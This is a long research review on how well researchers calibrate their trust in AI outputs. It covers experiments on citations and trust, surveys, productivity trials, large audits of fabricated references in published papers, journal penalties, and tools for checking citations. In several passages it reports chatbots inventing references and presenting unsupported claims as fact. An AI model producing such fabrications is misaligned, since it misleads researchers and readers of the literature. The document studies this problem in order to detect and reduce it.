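Most AI outputs never go through a random audit, so researchers decide on the spot whether to use, check or discard them. Their trust is calibrated if those decisions match how reliable the tool actually is. Few studies have measured this in researchers, so most of the evidence comes from experiments on the public, close observation of small groups, and surveys.

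### Measuring calibrated trust

To measure calibration, an experimenter needs outputs already known to be right or wrong. Suppose a researcher sees 100 extracted values, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. She accepts 76 of the right ones and 14 of the wrong ones. Her over-reliance is 14 ÷ 20, or 70%, and her under-reliance is 4 ÷ 80, or 5%. She makes the correct decision 82 times out of 100, only two more than if she had accepted every value without reading it.

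The two rates depend on how well she tells right from wrong and also on how readily she accepts anything at all. Psychologists separate these with a measure of discernment called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = Φ⁻¹(share of right outputs accepted) − Φ⁻¹(share of wrong outputs accepted),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on a bell curve. For this researcher, d′ is 1.64 − 0.52, or about 1.1. A warier colleague who accepts 64 of the right values and 8 of the wrong ones has an over-reliance of 40% and an under-reliance of 20%. Her d′ is also about 1.1. She lets fewer errors through only because she accepts less of everything. A warning that makes people trust every output a little less would have the same effect.

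A researcher who accepts a tool's answer may not have relied on it, because she may have known the answer already. Some experimenters therefore record her answer before showing her the tool's. If she first guesses a dose of 300 mg, the tool gives 600 mg and she settles on 500 mg, she has moved two-thirds of the way to the tool's answer. Psychologists call this fraction the weight of advice.

Over-reliance is harder to measure with accurate tools because they make few errors. If participants accept 14 of 20 wrong values, the measured rate is 70%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 46% to 88%. A tool that errs once in 100 outputs would need to produce about 2,000 to yield 20 errors, so experimenters often plant errors instead. But people who monitor highly reliable automation while doing other work often miss its failures, so an experiment in which a fifth of the outputs are wrong may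 make participants look more vigilant than they are at work.

Many studies avoid these difficulties by asking people to rate their trust on a scale, but a rating is weaker evidence than a choice about whether to use the output. Nobody can tell whether six out of seven is too high or too low without knowing how good the output was, and participants risk nothing by rating generously. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, point out that people who report more trust in a system do not necessarily rely on it more. Choices are imperfect evidence too, since a deadline can make someone use an answer she doubts, but they at least show what ends up in the work.

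### How citations sway the public

Two experiments tested how citations affect trust among the general public. The results may not apply to researchers, who know more about sources and have more to lose from a false one.

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed answers from Google's AI search summaries to 4,927 American adults. The answers covered nine questions, such as how often adults need vaccines and whether gun control reduces crime. Li and Aral varied the presentation but kept the wording the same. Participants rated each answer on five seven-point scales, including accuracy and believability.

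References raised participants' trust in an answer, and they raised it just as much when the links were broken or invented. Since the text was the same, participants who trusted an answer with bad references were not necessarily wrong about the answer. But a broken reference removes a reason for trust, and their ratings did not reflect that. The effect was statistically significant for three of the nine questions, which did not include the one about vaccines.

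Li and Aral also coloured parts of some answers to show how confident the model was. Some participants saw low-confidence text in orange, while others also saw high-confidence text in green. Both versions lowered trust, but orange alone lowered it more. In the paper's summary, Li and Aral describe this as a loss of trust whether confidence is high or low, but no participants saw green alone, so the experiment cannot show how that would affect trust.

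People who saw the colours also clicked less and spent less time on the answers. Designers intend such marks to show people what to check, but here they seem to have made people check less. If researchers react the same way, the marks would make them more wary of the output but no better at telling which parts to trust.

Clicks are hard to interpret, though, because they can come from interest as easily as from suspicion. Participants with more trust in the AI answers clicked on them more often but spent less time evaluating them.

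In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, 303 people each typed in ten questions of their own and received GPT-4 answers, cut to three sentences, with zero, one or five citations. Some participants got valid citations from a web search on the answer, and others got random citations taken from other people's questions. Citations raised trust, but five raised it no more than one did, and random citations raised it less than valid ones.

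Participants checked 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, or 9.8%, and more than half of those who saw citations never checked any. An answer counted as checked if the participant moved the mouse over a citation number to see the web address, so even fewer can have read the source. When participants checked an answer with random citations, they rated it 7.55 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations. The difference is not significant, but it suggests that a glance at a bad citation is enough to cancel the benefit of including one.

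Participants who checked a citation tended to trust the answer less. Because they chose whether to check, this correlation doesn't show whether doubt led them to check or the source led them to doubt the answer. Ding and colleagues favour the first explanation, on the theory that trusting someone means not monitoring them.

The two experiments had conflicting results on whether people penalise bad references, possibly because a citation taken from someone else's question often has a web address that is plainly about another subject, while an invented link can look right until somebody opens it. The difference Ding and colleagues found may also be less certain than it looks, because their comparison of zero, one and five citations treated about 3,040 ratings as independent, although each person supplied about ten.

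### Researchers at work

The think-aloud study by Gautam and colleagues gives the closest view of researchers' habits. Most of the 15 participants were doctoral students, and many had learned to do research before AI tools were common. Each spent 60 to 90 minutes exploring literature with AI tools.

Eleven of the 15 participants never reached a stable level of trust and had to rebuild it by checking again. One recalled that when they told ChatGPT a citation did not exist, it apologized and gave more citations. The same participant had also found real citations that were unrelated to the topic. Eight repeatedly checked names, years and references by hand, sometimes the same ones several times.

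All 15 found ways to cope with not knowing how the tools worked, and a common one was to judge a paper by its authors. They were more inclined to trust a paper by someone whose earlier work they knew to be good. Those who did not recognise the names looked at citation counts, the journal and the methods. Judging papers this way is sensible when choosing what to read, but it doesn't show whether the tool has reported a paper correctly. A well-known name can also make an error more convincing, for example when a tool gives the wrong dose from a trial by a famous pharmacologist.

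Ten participants limited AI to tasks they considered low-stakes, such as getting an overview of a field. This is a good way to limit the harm from errors if the stakes really are low. But one participant listed finding a research gap as an example of background use, and AI systems often mistake new ideas for old ones.

The study cannot show whether any of this made the participants' decisions more accurate, because nobody counted how many right and wrong outputs they accepted. People may also check more when an observer is listening, yet even here the checking was inconsistent. The paper's discussion describes participants as consistently verifying each output, but its results report repeated manual checking by only eight of the 15.

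### Judging research summaries

In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) tested 69 readers with a background in machine learning, most of whom had a doctorate or were working towards one. The team took 150 machine-learning papers from before ChatGPT's release and prepared three versions of each abstract: the original, an AI edit of the original, and one an AI model wrote from the rest of the paper. Each reader evaluated abstracts from three papers. Half the readers knew how each abstract had been written, and the other half had to guess.

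Readers who guessed were right 35 times out of 98 (36%), when chance would give 33%. They identified only 3 of the 33 fully AI-written abstracts and mistook 20 for purely human work. One reader credited an AI-written abstract to a well-educated researcher with a clear grasp of the problem. Yet the readers' confidence averaged about 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 4.

Readers rated one version of an abstract, then saw all three and picked a favourite. The table shows the average trust rating for each version, on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement with statements such as "the abstract is trustworthy") to +2 (strong agreement).

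| Version of the abstract | Readers who had to guess | Readers who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Written by AI | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Written by people | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Written by people, edited by AI | 0.28 | 0.83 |

Akpinar and colleagues conclude that disclosure raised trust even in AI-written abstracts. They base this on the average trust rating for these abstracts, which was significantly above neutral only among readers who received the disclosure. But the average rose only from 0.51 to 0.54 with disclosure. Most of the overall increase in trust came from the other two versions.

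Readers who knew the source of each abstract rated the edited ones and the originals about the same (0.83 and 0.78), but 55% chose the edited version as their favourite. Readers who had to guess showed no clear preference. Both groups chose the first version they had rated 22% of the time instead of the expected 33%, perhaps because they had looked at it closely and noticed its faults.

The experiment did not test calibration, because the team planted no errors, did not ask readers to compare the abstracts with the papers, and did not measure whether the AI versions were accurate. The readers who preferred the edited abstracts may have been right. The team also used a small model from 2024, Llama 3.1 8B, and newer models write better. The experiment does show that training in a field, even machine learning, does not let people identify AI text by its style. A researcher therefore cannot count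 on noticing which paragraphs of a colleague's draft need the extra checks that AI text deserves.

### What surveys find about trust and checking

Researchers have become less trusting of AI tools as their use has grown. Wiley's *AI Adoption Jumps to 84% Among Researchers* describes the publisher's survey of 2,430 researchers in August 2025. According to Research Information's *Researchers’ AI expectations undergo “significant reality check”*, the share using AI tools rose from 57% in 2024 to 84%, and 85% of respondents said that AI had made them more efficient. Wilkins, writing for Futurism, reports that 51% of scientists in the 2024 survey worried about hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). Broken House Company's *Researchers’ trust in AI declines despite increased adoption* (2026), a company blog post on the same surveys, gives 64% for 2025.

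Falling trust in improving tools could mean that researchers trusted them too much in 2024 and now judge them better, or that researchers are becoming too suspicious. The people who adopted AI in 2025 may also have been more sceptical from the start. A survey of worries cannot show which explanation is right, because it does not measure how often the tools were wrong for the people who answered.

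Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, report that scientists save just under seven hours a week on average with AI. The survey covered 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, and the average applies to those who reported a net saving (Campus Technology, *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs*, 2026). Codreanu told Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that 89% of the scientists who save time spend more than a tenth of that time checking outputs, and 46% spend more than a quarter.

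A quarter of seven hours is 105 minutes, which would be enough to check 21 claims a week at five minutes each, or about half the claims in a report like the one on the supplement. Many scientists mostly use AI for things that are quicker to check, such as code they can test by running it. But anyone who reads several cited reports a week with only that much time for checking must be taking most of the claims on trust.

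Usage logs avoid some problems of self-reports. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists on a ChatGPT plan for academics. The scientists followed up about a third of requests by asking the model to clarify, check or revise its output. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request needed more expertise. Calibrated users would do this if harder requests produce more errors. However, a request for a shorter paragraph also counts as a follow-up, and the logs do not show when a scientist opened a paper to check a claim.

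*58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026), a Chinese news article on the same study, reports that about 45% of the scientists who answered the study's survey said the time they spend checking or correcting responses limits the value of AI. All of them had signed up for the plan, so they were probably keener on AI than most scientists.

Scientists also seem to adjust which tasks they give to AI. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) analyses about 207,000 research sessions with Claude. According to a summary in Business Science Daily, *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), scientists use AI most where the model already performs well, rather than on the problems they find hardest. This suggests that they have some sense of which tasks to trust it with. It does not show that they can tell a good answer from a bad one within a task, which they need to do when a usually reliable tool makes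 a mistake.

The most worrying survey result comes from *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, which draws on 527 accounts in which researchers described a single programming task and how they checked the AI's work. Over half mentioned running the code, but few mentioned automated tests or review by another person. Code can run without errors and still compute the wrong average. Respondents' confidence in their evaluation was unrelated to the checks they described, and was most closely related to their confidence in the tool and in themselves. Some respondents will have run tests without mentioning them, which would make any real relationship look weaker. But if the result holds, researchers' confidence that they have checked the code enough is poor evidence that they have.

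Researchers may also want to check more than they manage to. Ai2, a non-profit AI laboratory, interviewed 17 scientists about what they want to verify and keep under human control. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* (2026) gives examples of checks that delegated work needs, such as whether a literature review overlooked conflicting evidence. This check is among the most laborious, because it may require repeating the search.

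### Experts who misjudged their own speed

The time savings in these surveys are self-reported. 许 quotes Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville, who doubts them because people, especially AI enthusiasts, are bad at judging their own productivity. A randomised trial with software developers supports Glynn's general point that people misjudge their productivity.

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, recruited 16 developers who had worked on the software projects in the study for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and the researchers randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut the time by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had cut the time by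 20%, but tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

The participants used less than 44% of the code that the AI tool generated, and most reported reading every line, so the trial does not measure over-reliance on wrong code. It shows that skilled people working on material they knew well could be wrong even about whether the tool was helping. Writing prompts, waiting, reviewing and repairing all take time, and people seem to underestimate how much.

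The slowdown itself is probably out of date. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) describes a larger follow-up with newer tools. Developers from the first trial were an estimated 18% faster with AI, and new recruits 4% faster, although both estimates were also consistent with no effect. METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others left out the tasks they most wanted to use AI for.

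The surveys' claims are more plausible if the tools do save time, but there is still reason to distrust self-estimates after the follow-up. The developers in the first trial had just finished the work and were still wrong about whether the tools had sped them up or slowed them down. Survey respondents have to estimate a typical week from memory, without a comparison.

### Does expertise help?

Detecting an error often takes expert knowledge. A pharmacologist may see at once that 6,000 mg of a herb is an implausible dose, while a historian would have to look it up. Participants in the think-aloud study used their own experience to judge output. One assessed a set of plots by comparing their error bars and number of data points with those in earlier projects. Another worried that students would not know whether the information applied to their problem.

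Knowledge helps only if researchers use it, and expertise does not seem to guarantee that they will. Among the researchers who described their coding, less experienced programmers trusted the AI more than themselves, while experienced ones trusted themselves more. Their trust seemed to match their skill, but the checks they described varied little with experience. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were no better at spotting wrong answers. General education has a mixed effect too. In Li and Aral's experiment, people with a college degree trusted AI answers more than others did, but references swayed them less.

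Expertise in a field doesn't guarantee knowledge of how a particular tool fails. A research assistant who has checked 200 of Elicit's values may know which items it tends to get wrong better than a senior ecologist does.

Expertise probably helps researchers spot errors in their own field that look wrong to an expert. It should help much less with errors that look normal. If a report gives 300 mg for a trial that used 600 mg, and both are common doses, a pharmacologist would have to check the paper to catch the error, like anyone else. None of these studies tested the same researchers inside and outside their fields, so this remains an inference.

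Gautam and colleagues found AI tools particularly valuable for a first look at an unfamiliar field. This may also be where researchers are least protected from the tools' errors, because they do not know the field's usual doses or respected authors and may not know enough to suspect that anything is missing.

### Illusions of understanding

Messeri and Crockett argue in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024) that someone could accept only true claims and still be badly misled about how much she knows. They start from research on how people depend on one another's knowledge. People who have access to an explanation tend to mistake that access for their own understanding. AI tools encourage the same mistake because they seem to offer more knowledge than any colleague, without a colleague's biases.

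Messeri and Crockett describe three such illusions. In an illusion of explanatory depth, the researcher reads a clear report on the supplement and believes she understands how it affects anxiety, but could not explain it without the report. In an illusion of exploratory breadth, she believes she has considered every reasonable hypothesis, but has considered only those the tool can easily test. In an illusion of objectivity, she believes the tool has no point of view, although its output reflects its training data and its developers' choices.

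They add that these illusions are more dangerous when a whole field shares them. Questions and methods that suit AI may crowd out the rest if everyone uses similar tools, and fewer people will be left who would notice what is missing. The result would be a science in which "we produce more but understand less".

One reply is that scientists have always relied on tools they don't fully understand. Few biologists could build their microscope or derive the statistics their software runs, but they can rely on both because other people have tested them. On this view, someone must establish that a tool is reliable, but each user need not understand how it works. The reply is sound for a well-tested task such as extracting sample sizes. It is weaker for open-ended reports, whose reliability nobody has established to the same degree. It also does not answer the concern about whole fields, because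 language models share many of their mistakes, whereas different colleagues tend to make different ones.

Another reply is that AI can free time for understanding. An AI answer can also prompt people to look for an explanation, as the Jacobian counterexample did for van den Essen. But van den Essen had decades of experience with the problem, and a researcher with a review due soon may stop at the answer.

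Messeri and Crockett extrapolate their argument from research on human thinking, and there is little direct evidence on scientists who use AI. Codreanu and colleagues point out that debates about such concerns have so far had little data to draw on, and their own survey gives mixed evidence on whether AI narrows research. Scientists reported a shift towards safer questions, which suggests narrowing, but they also reported more insights from other fields. Those extra insights would count against narrowing, but the answer is hard to interpret because scientists with an illusion of breadth would give it too.

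Liao and colleagues found that scientists exploring research directions often ask an AI model to propose what to investigate. Elisabeth Bik, a research-integrity consultant quoted by 许, fears that studies will converge on the same popular topics. Liao says nobody yet knows how many of the AI's ideas end up in papers.

Measures of reliance would miss an illusion of understanding. An experimenter could detect one by having two groups of researchers learn about the supplement, one from an AI report and the other from the trials. Each person would predict how well she could explain the evidence, then explain it without notes. The illusion is the gap between how well she expected to do and how well she did. If the argument is right, that gap should be larger in the group that read the AI report.

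### The missing experiments

None of the studies of researchers described here recorded how many right and wrong outputs the researchers accepted. Gautam and colleagues watched researchers check outputs but did not score their decisions. Akpinar and colleagues controlled what researchers read but planted no errors in it. The surveys collected opinions and estimates of time, and the usage logs recorded requests without showing what the scientists did with the answers. Audits of published papers count the errors that got through, but not the ones researchers caught.

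A direct test would not need to be very large. If one claim in ten is wrong, a 40-claim report contains four errors. Estimating over-reliance to within 10 percentage points takes about 96 errors, or 24 reports per condition. In practice it would take more reports, because one person's decisions resemble each other. With twice as many reports, each researcher could judge one in her own field and one outside it, which would settle much of the argument about expertise.

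Making the test resemble real work is harder. Participants would have to use the claims in work that matters to them, under their usual time pressure and without knowing that someone had planted errors. The experimenters would have to correct those errors before anyone published them. Errors should also be as rare as they are in current tools, which makes the experiment longer and more expensive. Two further experiments would follow the same researchers over several months. One would test whether their trust falls after they discover a serious error, and how quickly it returns. The other would test whether they notice when an update makes the tool less accurate, as happened when Elicit changed its default mode.

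## How many unchecked errors reach published papers?

Fabricated references are a good test of how many errors get past everyone, because a title search usually shows whether a cited work exists. If an invented reference appears in print, the authors did not check it carefully in the final version, and no editor or reviewer caught it. Two audits from May 2026 searched millions of papers for such references.

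### Counting references that match nothing

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four archives. arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities) host preprints, which are papers that authors post before peer review. The fourth, PubMed Central, holds biomedical journal articles, and the team sampled a random tenth of its recent papers.

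Software looked up each title in two large databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and matched 95.1%. Many of the rest were websites and other non-academic sources, or titles that the software had misread. A language model removed the non-academic entries and repaired the titles, and another search cut the unmatched share to 1.54%. The team then searched Google Scholar for the remaining titles.

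A reference that still had no match was not necessarily fabricated, because researchers have always cited obscure works that no database lists. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the share of unmatched references in the years before language models as a baseline and counted only the excess as fabricated. For example, if 1.0% of references had no match before and 1.3% have none now, the estimated rate of fabrication is 0.3%. This method estimates how many references are fabricated but doesn't identify which ones.

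| Archive | Share of references fabricated, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Extending the trend to December gives 146,932 fabricated references in the four archives in 2025.

Unmatched references are spread thinly over many papers. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. This looks more like many authors accepting a few bad suggestions among good ones than a few fraudsters inventing whole bibliographies.

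The estimate depends on the baseline staying constant. If authors now cite more software, datasets and other material that databases cover poorly, some of the excess is not fabrication. But fabricated references were more common in papers whose abstracts looked AI-assisted, and in subfields with more such papers (a correlation of 0.44). This suggests that language models caused much of the rise.

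### Who let them through

Less experienced authors were more likely to include fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues counted the papers each last author had published by 2022. Papers with fabricated references had last authors who had published 62% less in arXiv, 63% less in bioRxiv, 73% less in SSRN and 27% less in PubMed Central than the last authors on similar papers from the same field and time. Newcomers know less of the literature, so they are less likely to notice that an invented title is odd. They may also use AI more, which could lead to more fabricated references even if they check each suggestion as carefully as anyone else.

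Papers by one author or a small team had higher error rates than papers by large teams. This may be because co-authors catch one another's errors, or because large teams rely less on AI for their references.

Recognizing an author's name does little to protect readers from fabricated references. The real researchers named in such references had on average 69% more publications than those named in comparable genuine references. Some researchers in the think-aloud study by Gautam and colleagues judged papers by whether they knew the authors, which would make these fabricated references look more credible.

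arXiv's moderators reject some submissions before they appear. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 rejected manuscripts and found that 2.2% of the references in them were fabricated by August 2025, more than four times the rate in accepted ones. Even so, an estimated 78.8% of fabricated references passed moderation. The moderators do not set out to audit reference lists, so they probably rejected these manuscripts for other faults.

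Journals did little better. The team found the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references, and 85.3% of the fabricated references were still there. Rates were markedly lower in the highest-impact journals and markedly higher in the lowest-impact ones, with no clear trend in between.

### A count in biomedicine

Maxim Topaz, who studies AI in healthcare at Columbia University, started the other audit after a fabricated reference got into his own manuscript. He had used a chatbot to polish a commentary and had checked all of the citations because he knew that such tools invent references, according to an interview by 林 (2026), *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*. A journal editor still found one that did not exist. CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find* reports that it had already passed several layers of peer review. A tool that rewrites a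 text can add a reference after the author has checked the list, so authors need to check the final version.

In a letter to *The Lancet*, Topaz and colleagues reported using software to check 97.1 million references in 2,471,758 papers, according to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026). The papers entered PubMed Central's open-access collection between January 2023 and 18 February 2026. The software classed 4,046 of the references, in 2,810 papers, as fabricated. About 1 paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference in 2023, compared with 1 in 458 in 2025 and 1 in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

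Most of the affected papers (91%) had only one or two fabricated references. The worst case described in CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) was a paper on a urological operation that had 18 nonexistent references among the 30 checked. The fabricated references fitted the paper's narrow topic and named real urologists.

The rate of fake citations was 57% higher in review articles than in other papers. Reviews have longer reference lists, which may explain part of the difference. The higher rate still matters to patients, because guideline writers rely on reviews. At the time of the audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*.

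### Why the audits disagree about PubMed Central

Zhao and colleagues estimate that about 1 in 370 references in PubMed Central was fabricated in August 2025. Topaz and colleagues found 1 in 24,000, a rate about 65 times lower.

| | Zhao and colleagues | Topaz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | Random tenth of recent papers, 2020 to 2025 | Open-access collection, January 2023 to February 2026 |
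| Eligible references | Academic references with or without an identifier | Only references with a PubMed identifier |
| What counts as fabricated | Unmatched titles in excess of the earlier baseline | A title that is in none of four databases, after several filters |
| Rate | 0.27% in August 2025 | 0.004% over the whole period |

About a factor of three in the gap between the two estimates comes from their different dates. Topaz's figure is an average over three years, including 2023, when fabricated references were rare. In the last quarter of 2025, his team found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. With about 39 eligible references per paper, that is roughly 1 in 7,700 references, still about 20 times lower than the estimate by Zhao and colleagues.

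Much of the remaining gap probably comes from which references were eligible. PubMed gives each work it lists a numeric identifier, so an invented work has none of its own. A reference to an invented work can include an identifier only if a person or software attached one from a different paper. A reader's comment under Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) suggests that publishers' matching software often does this.

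Topaz's team excluded the 23% of references without an identifier, and most fabricated references are probably in that group. If the 0.27% rate is right and nearly all the fabricated references are in that group, about 1.2% of the group is fabricated, which is plausible.

The standard of proof also differed. Topaz's software compared each reference with the record for its identifier. If they did not match, it filtered out harmless discrepancies, such as shortened titles, and searched four databases for the title. If the work existed under another identifier, the software recorded an ordinary error rather than a fabrication. The system's precision was 91%, so about 360 of the 4,046 flagged references may not be fabricated. Nobody measured its recall, so it is unknown how many fabricated references it missed.

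Topaz's count is best read as a minimum. Zhao and colleagues' estimate is probably closer to the true rate, but any drift in the baseline would affect it. Both audits miss references that combine a real title with false authors, a false journal or a false date. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education papers, found 17 such references.

### What the counts leave out

The audits cannot establish how a particular fabricated reference got into a paper. Topaz and colleagues mention paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts), deliberate misconduct and careless use of AI as possible causes. Some authors may have read a real paper and then had a chatbot format the reference. Fortune (2026) reported that the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, gave this explanation for some of the fabricated references in its papers.

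The timing doesn't establish the cause either. Both audits found the steepest rise from mid-2024, well over a year after ChatGPT's release. Topaz and colleagues attribute the delay partly to the 100 to 200 days journals take to publish a paper. But the rise came at about the same time in preprints, which don't go through that process. Zhao and colleagues suggest that authors began to rely on AI tools that search the web and generate citations.

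Tools built for literature search are probably not the main source of fabricated references in published papers. Tay, a university librarian, tested 100 references and concluded that such tools almost never invent them. If that is right, most fabricated references come from general chatbots, and the audits are better evidence of researchers' habits than of the reliability of specialised tools.

The audits also don't show how often authors caught an invented reference before submitting. Suppose 27% of the references that AI tools suggest are fabricated, a rate within the range found in experiments from 2023 to 2025. If authors take 1% of their references from AI and check none of them, 0.27% of all references will be fabricated. If they take 10% from AI and catch nine in ten of the fabricated ones, the rate will be the same. The published rate could therefore result from either no checking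 or fairly careful checking. To tell which, someone would have to compare authors' drafts with what they submitted.

Subtler mistakes are probably much more common. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that fabricated references are "low-hanging fruit" and that inaccurate, biased or incomplete citations are a bigger problem. Deep research agents produce unsupported claims far more often than invented sources, but nobody can calculate the published rate from that without knowing how many of those claims authors correct before publication. People make such mistakes too. According to CIDRAP, systematic reviews have found errors in about a quarter of the references in medical journals.

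### Penalties

In May 2026 arXiv clarified that authors who submit AI output without checking it face a one-year ban, followed by a condition on later submissions, 404 Media reported. The penalty applies only if there is "incontrovertible evidence", such as a reference to a non-existent paper or a chatbot's instruction to fill in the real numbers, according to CERN Courier (2026). arXiv reasons that such a lapse makes the whole paper untrustworthy. That goes too far for a paper with one bad reference among 60, but the error is a good reason to check the rest.

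Integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Others find it too harsh. In Times Higher Education's *Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?*, the economist Jim Miller compared the offence to speeding.

Some journals go further than arXiv. *人工智能虚构史料、伪造文献频现，多家期刊声明抵制* (岳, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Chinese journal *Science Technology and Engineering* announced it would reject or retract papers with fabricated references and refuse all submissions from their authors for three to five years, or permanently. The journal's definition of fabrication includes deliberately misrepresenting real references and citing long lists of works the authors have not read. These offences are closer to the errors that matter most, but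 they are much harder to prove.

The open-access publisher PLOS does not automatically treat a fabricated reference as misconduct, because misconduct requires intent. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former editors of medical journals, argue that any published paper with a hallucinated reference should be retracted. Topaz would retract a paper only when such references are central to its conclusions, and correct the rest. Topaz's rule better serves readers who want to know whether the findings hold, but retracting every such paper gives authors a stronger reason to check their references.

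### Automated checks

Software can check references before peer review begins. Sabine Kleinert, deputy editor of *The Lancet*, told 林 (2026), in *追问“幽灵文献” 对话《柳叶刀》副主编*, that the journal's editors use it to find references that have no match in databases. She said they reject papers with inappropriate hallucinated references, even after accepting them. Taylor & Francis returns suspect references to the author and usually rejects the paper if there are more than a few. The AI conference ICLR hired GPTZero, an AI-detection company, to check submissions after the company found 50 invented references in papers under review.

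Such checks find errors that reviewers miss. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) reports that ACL, a conference on language technology, checked the final versions of its accepted papers in 2026 and found references to non-existent work in more than 100 of them. Russinovich and colleagues, cited in *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026), used automated checks costing a few cents per paper and found that about 1 in 20 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS and USENIX Security conferences had at least two references that were probably fabricated.

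False alarms are the main difficulty. Badalova and Mayr tried five free tools on 104 references from three documents. They had checked the references by hand and found problems in 33, including wrong details and invented references.

| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
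| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

Almost a third of the references in this test had problems, whereas fabricated references are rare in most submissions. In 10,000 references with a fabrication rate of 0.27%, a tool with RefChecker's error rates would catch about 26 of the 27 fabricated references but also flag about 5,000 sound ones. An editor who sees that many false alarms will soon ignore them. The tools may do better at a journal that receives reference lists as structured data, since some of the errors came from reading PDFs. Extra filters can make most of the flags correct, as in Topaz's system, but they may also make a tool miss more fabricated references.

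Checking will also become harder as fabricated references accumulate. Once several papers cite the same invented work, Google Scholar may list it as a cited item, and a search for the title will then return an entry. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of these entries. Their method accepts a title that Google Scholar consistently shows in several papers' reference lists, so it would count some fabricated references as real.

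There is little evidence yet on whether penalties or screening have reduced the number of fabricated references in print. Both audits use data from before arXiv clarified its penalties. A November 2026 headline in Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) suggested that hallucinated references "may be a thing of the past", but a headline is weak evidence. If the number does fall, the cause could as easily be better models as stricter journals.

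Fabricated references could become rarer without researchers checking more. An author can avoid arXiv's ban by running a reference checker and deleting whatever it flags, without opening any of the cited papers. As more authors do this, fabricated references will become a poorer measure of how carefully researchers check their sources. Auditors will then have to test whether the cited papers support the claims they are cited for.

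## Which designs get researchers to check?

Penalties and screening apply to finished papers, but a tool's designers can encourage checking earlier, while the researcher is looking at the output. They can make her stop and approve each stage, make her think before she sees the answer, or make checking quick, so that she has less reason to skip it.

### Mandatory checkpoints

CoSLR, a tool for systematic reviews, stops at three points until the researcher has approved the search strategy, chosen which papers to include, and validated the final report. It retrieves no papers before the search strategy is approved. Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, asked 63 people who had tried CoSLR how much they trusted its summaries and reports without further human checking. On a scale from 1 to 5, 22 people answered 4 or 5, 22 chose the midpoint, and 19 answered 1 or 2.

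The team concludes that about a third of users would let unverified text through, but the survey is weak evidence for that. Participants used CoSLR for about 15 minutes, and nobody completed a review. The survey recorded what they said about their trust, not what they did at the checkpoints, and it had no comparison group. Participants who trusted the output more also expected to save more time, which may just mean that some liked AI more than others.

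Even without the survey, the design has an obvious weakness, because a researcher can pass a checkpoint with a single click without reading anything. Islam and colleagues suggest asking for more effort where an unnoticed error would do the most damage, such as when choosing papers and in the final synthesis. At these points, the software could require the researcher to open a cited source or confirm particular values against the evidence. They have not yet tested this.

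### Thinking before seeing the answer

Cognitive forcing means interrupting people as they make a decision so that they think the problem through instead of accepting the first plausible answer. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" are used for the same purpose.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested forcing designs on 199 crowd workers. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI gave advice that was wrong a quarter of the time. Some participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs: they made their own choice first, waited 30 seconds for the advice, or saw it only if they clicked a button. The table shows how well participants picked the ingredient to remove.

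| | No AI | Advice with explanation | Advice with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

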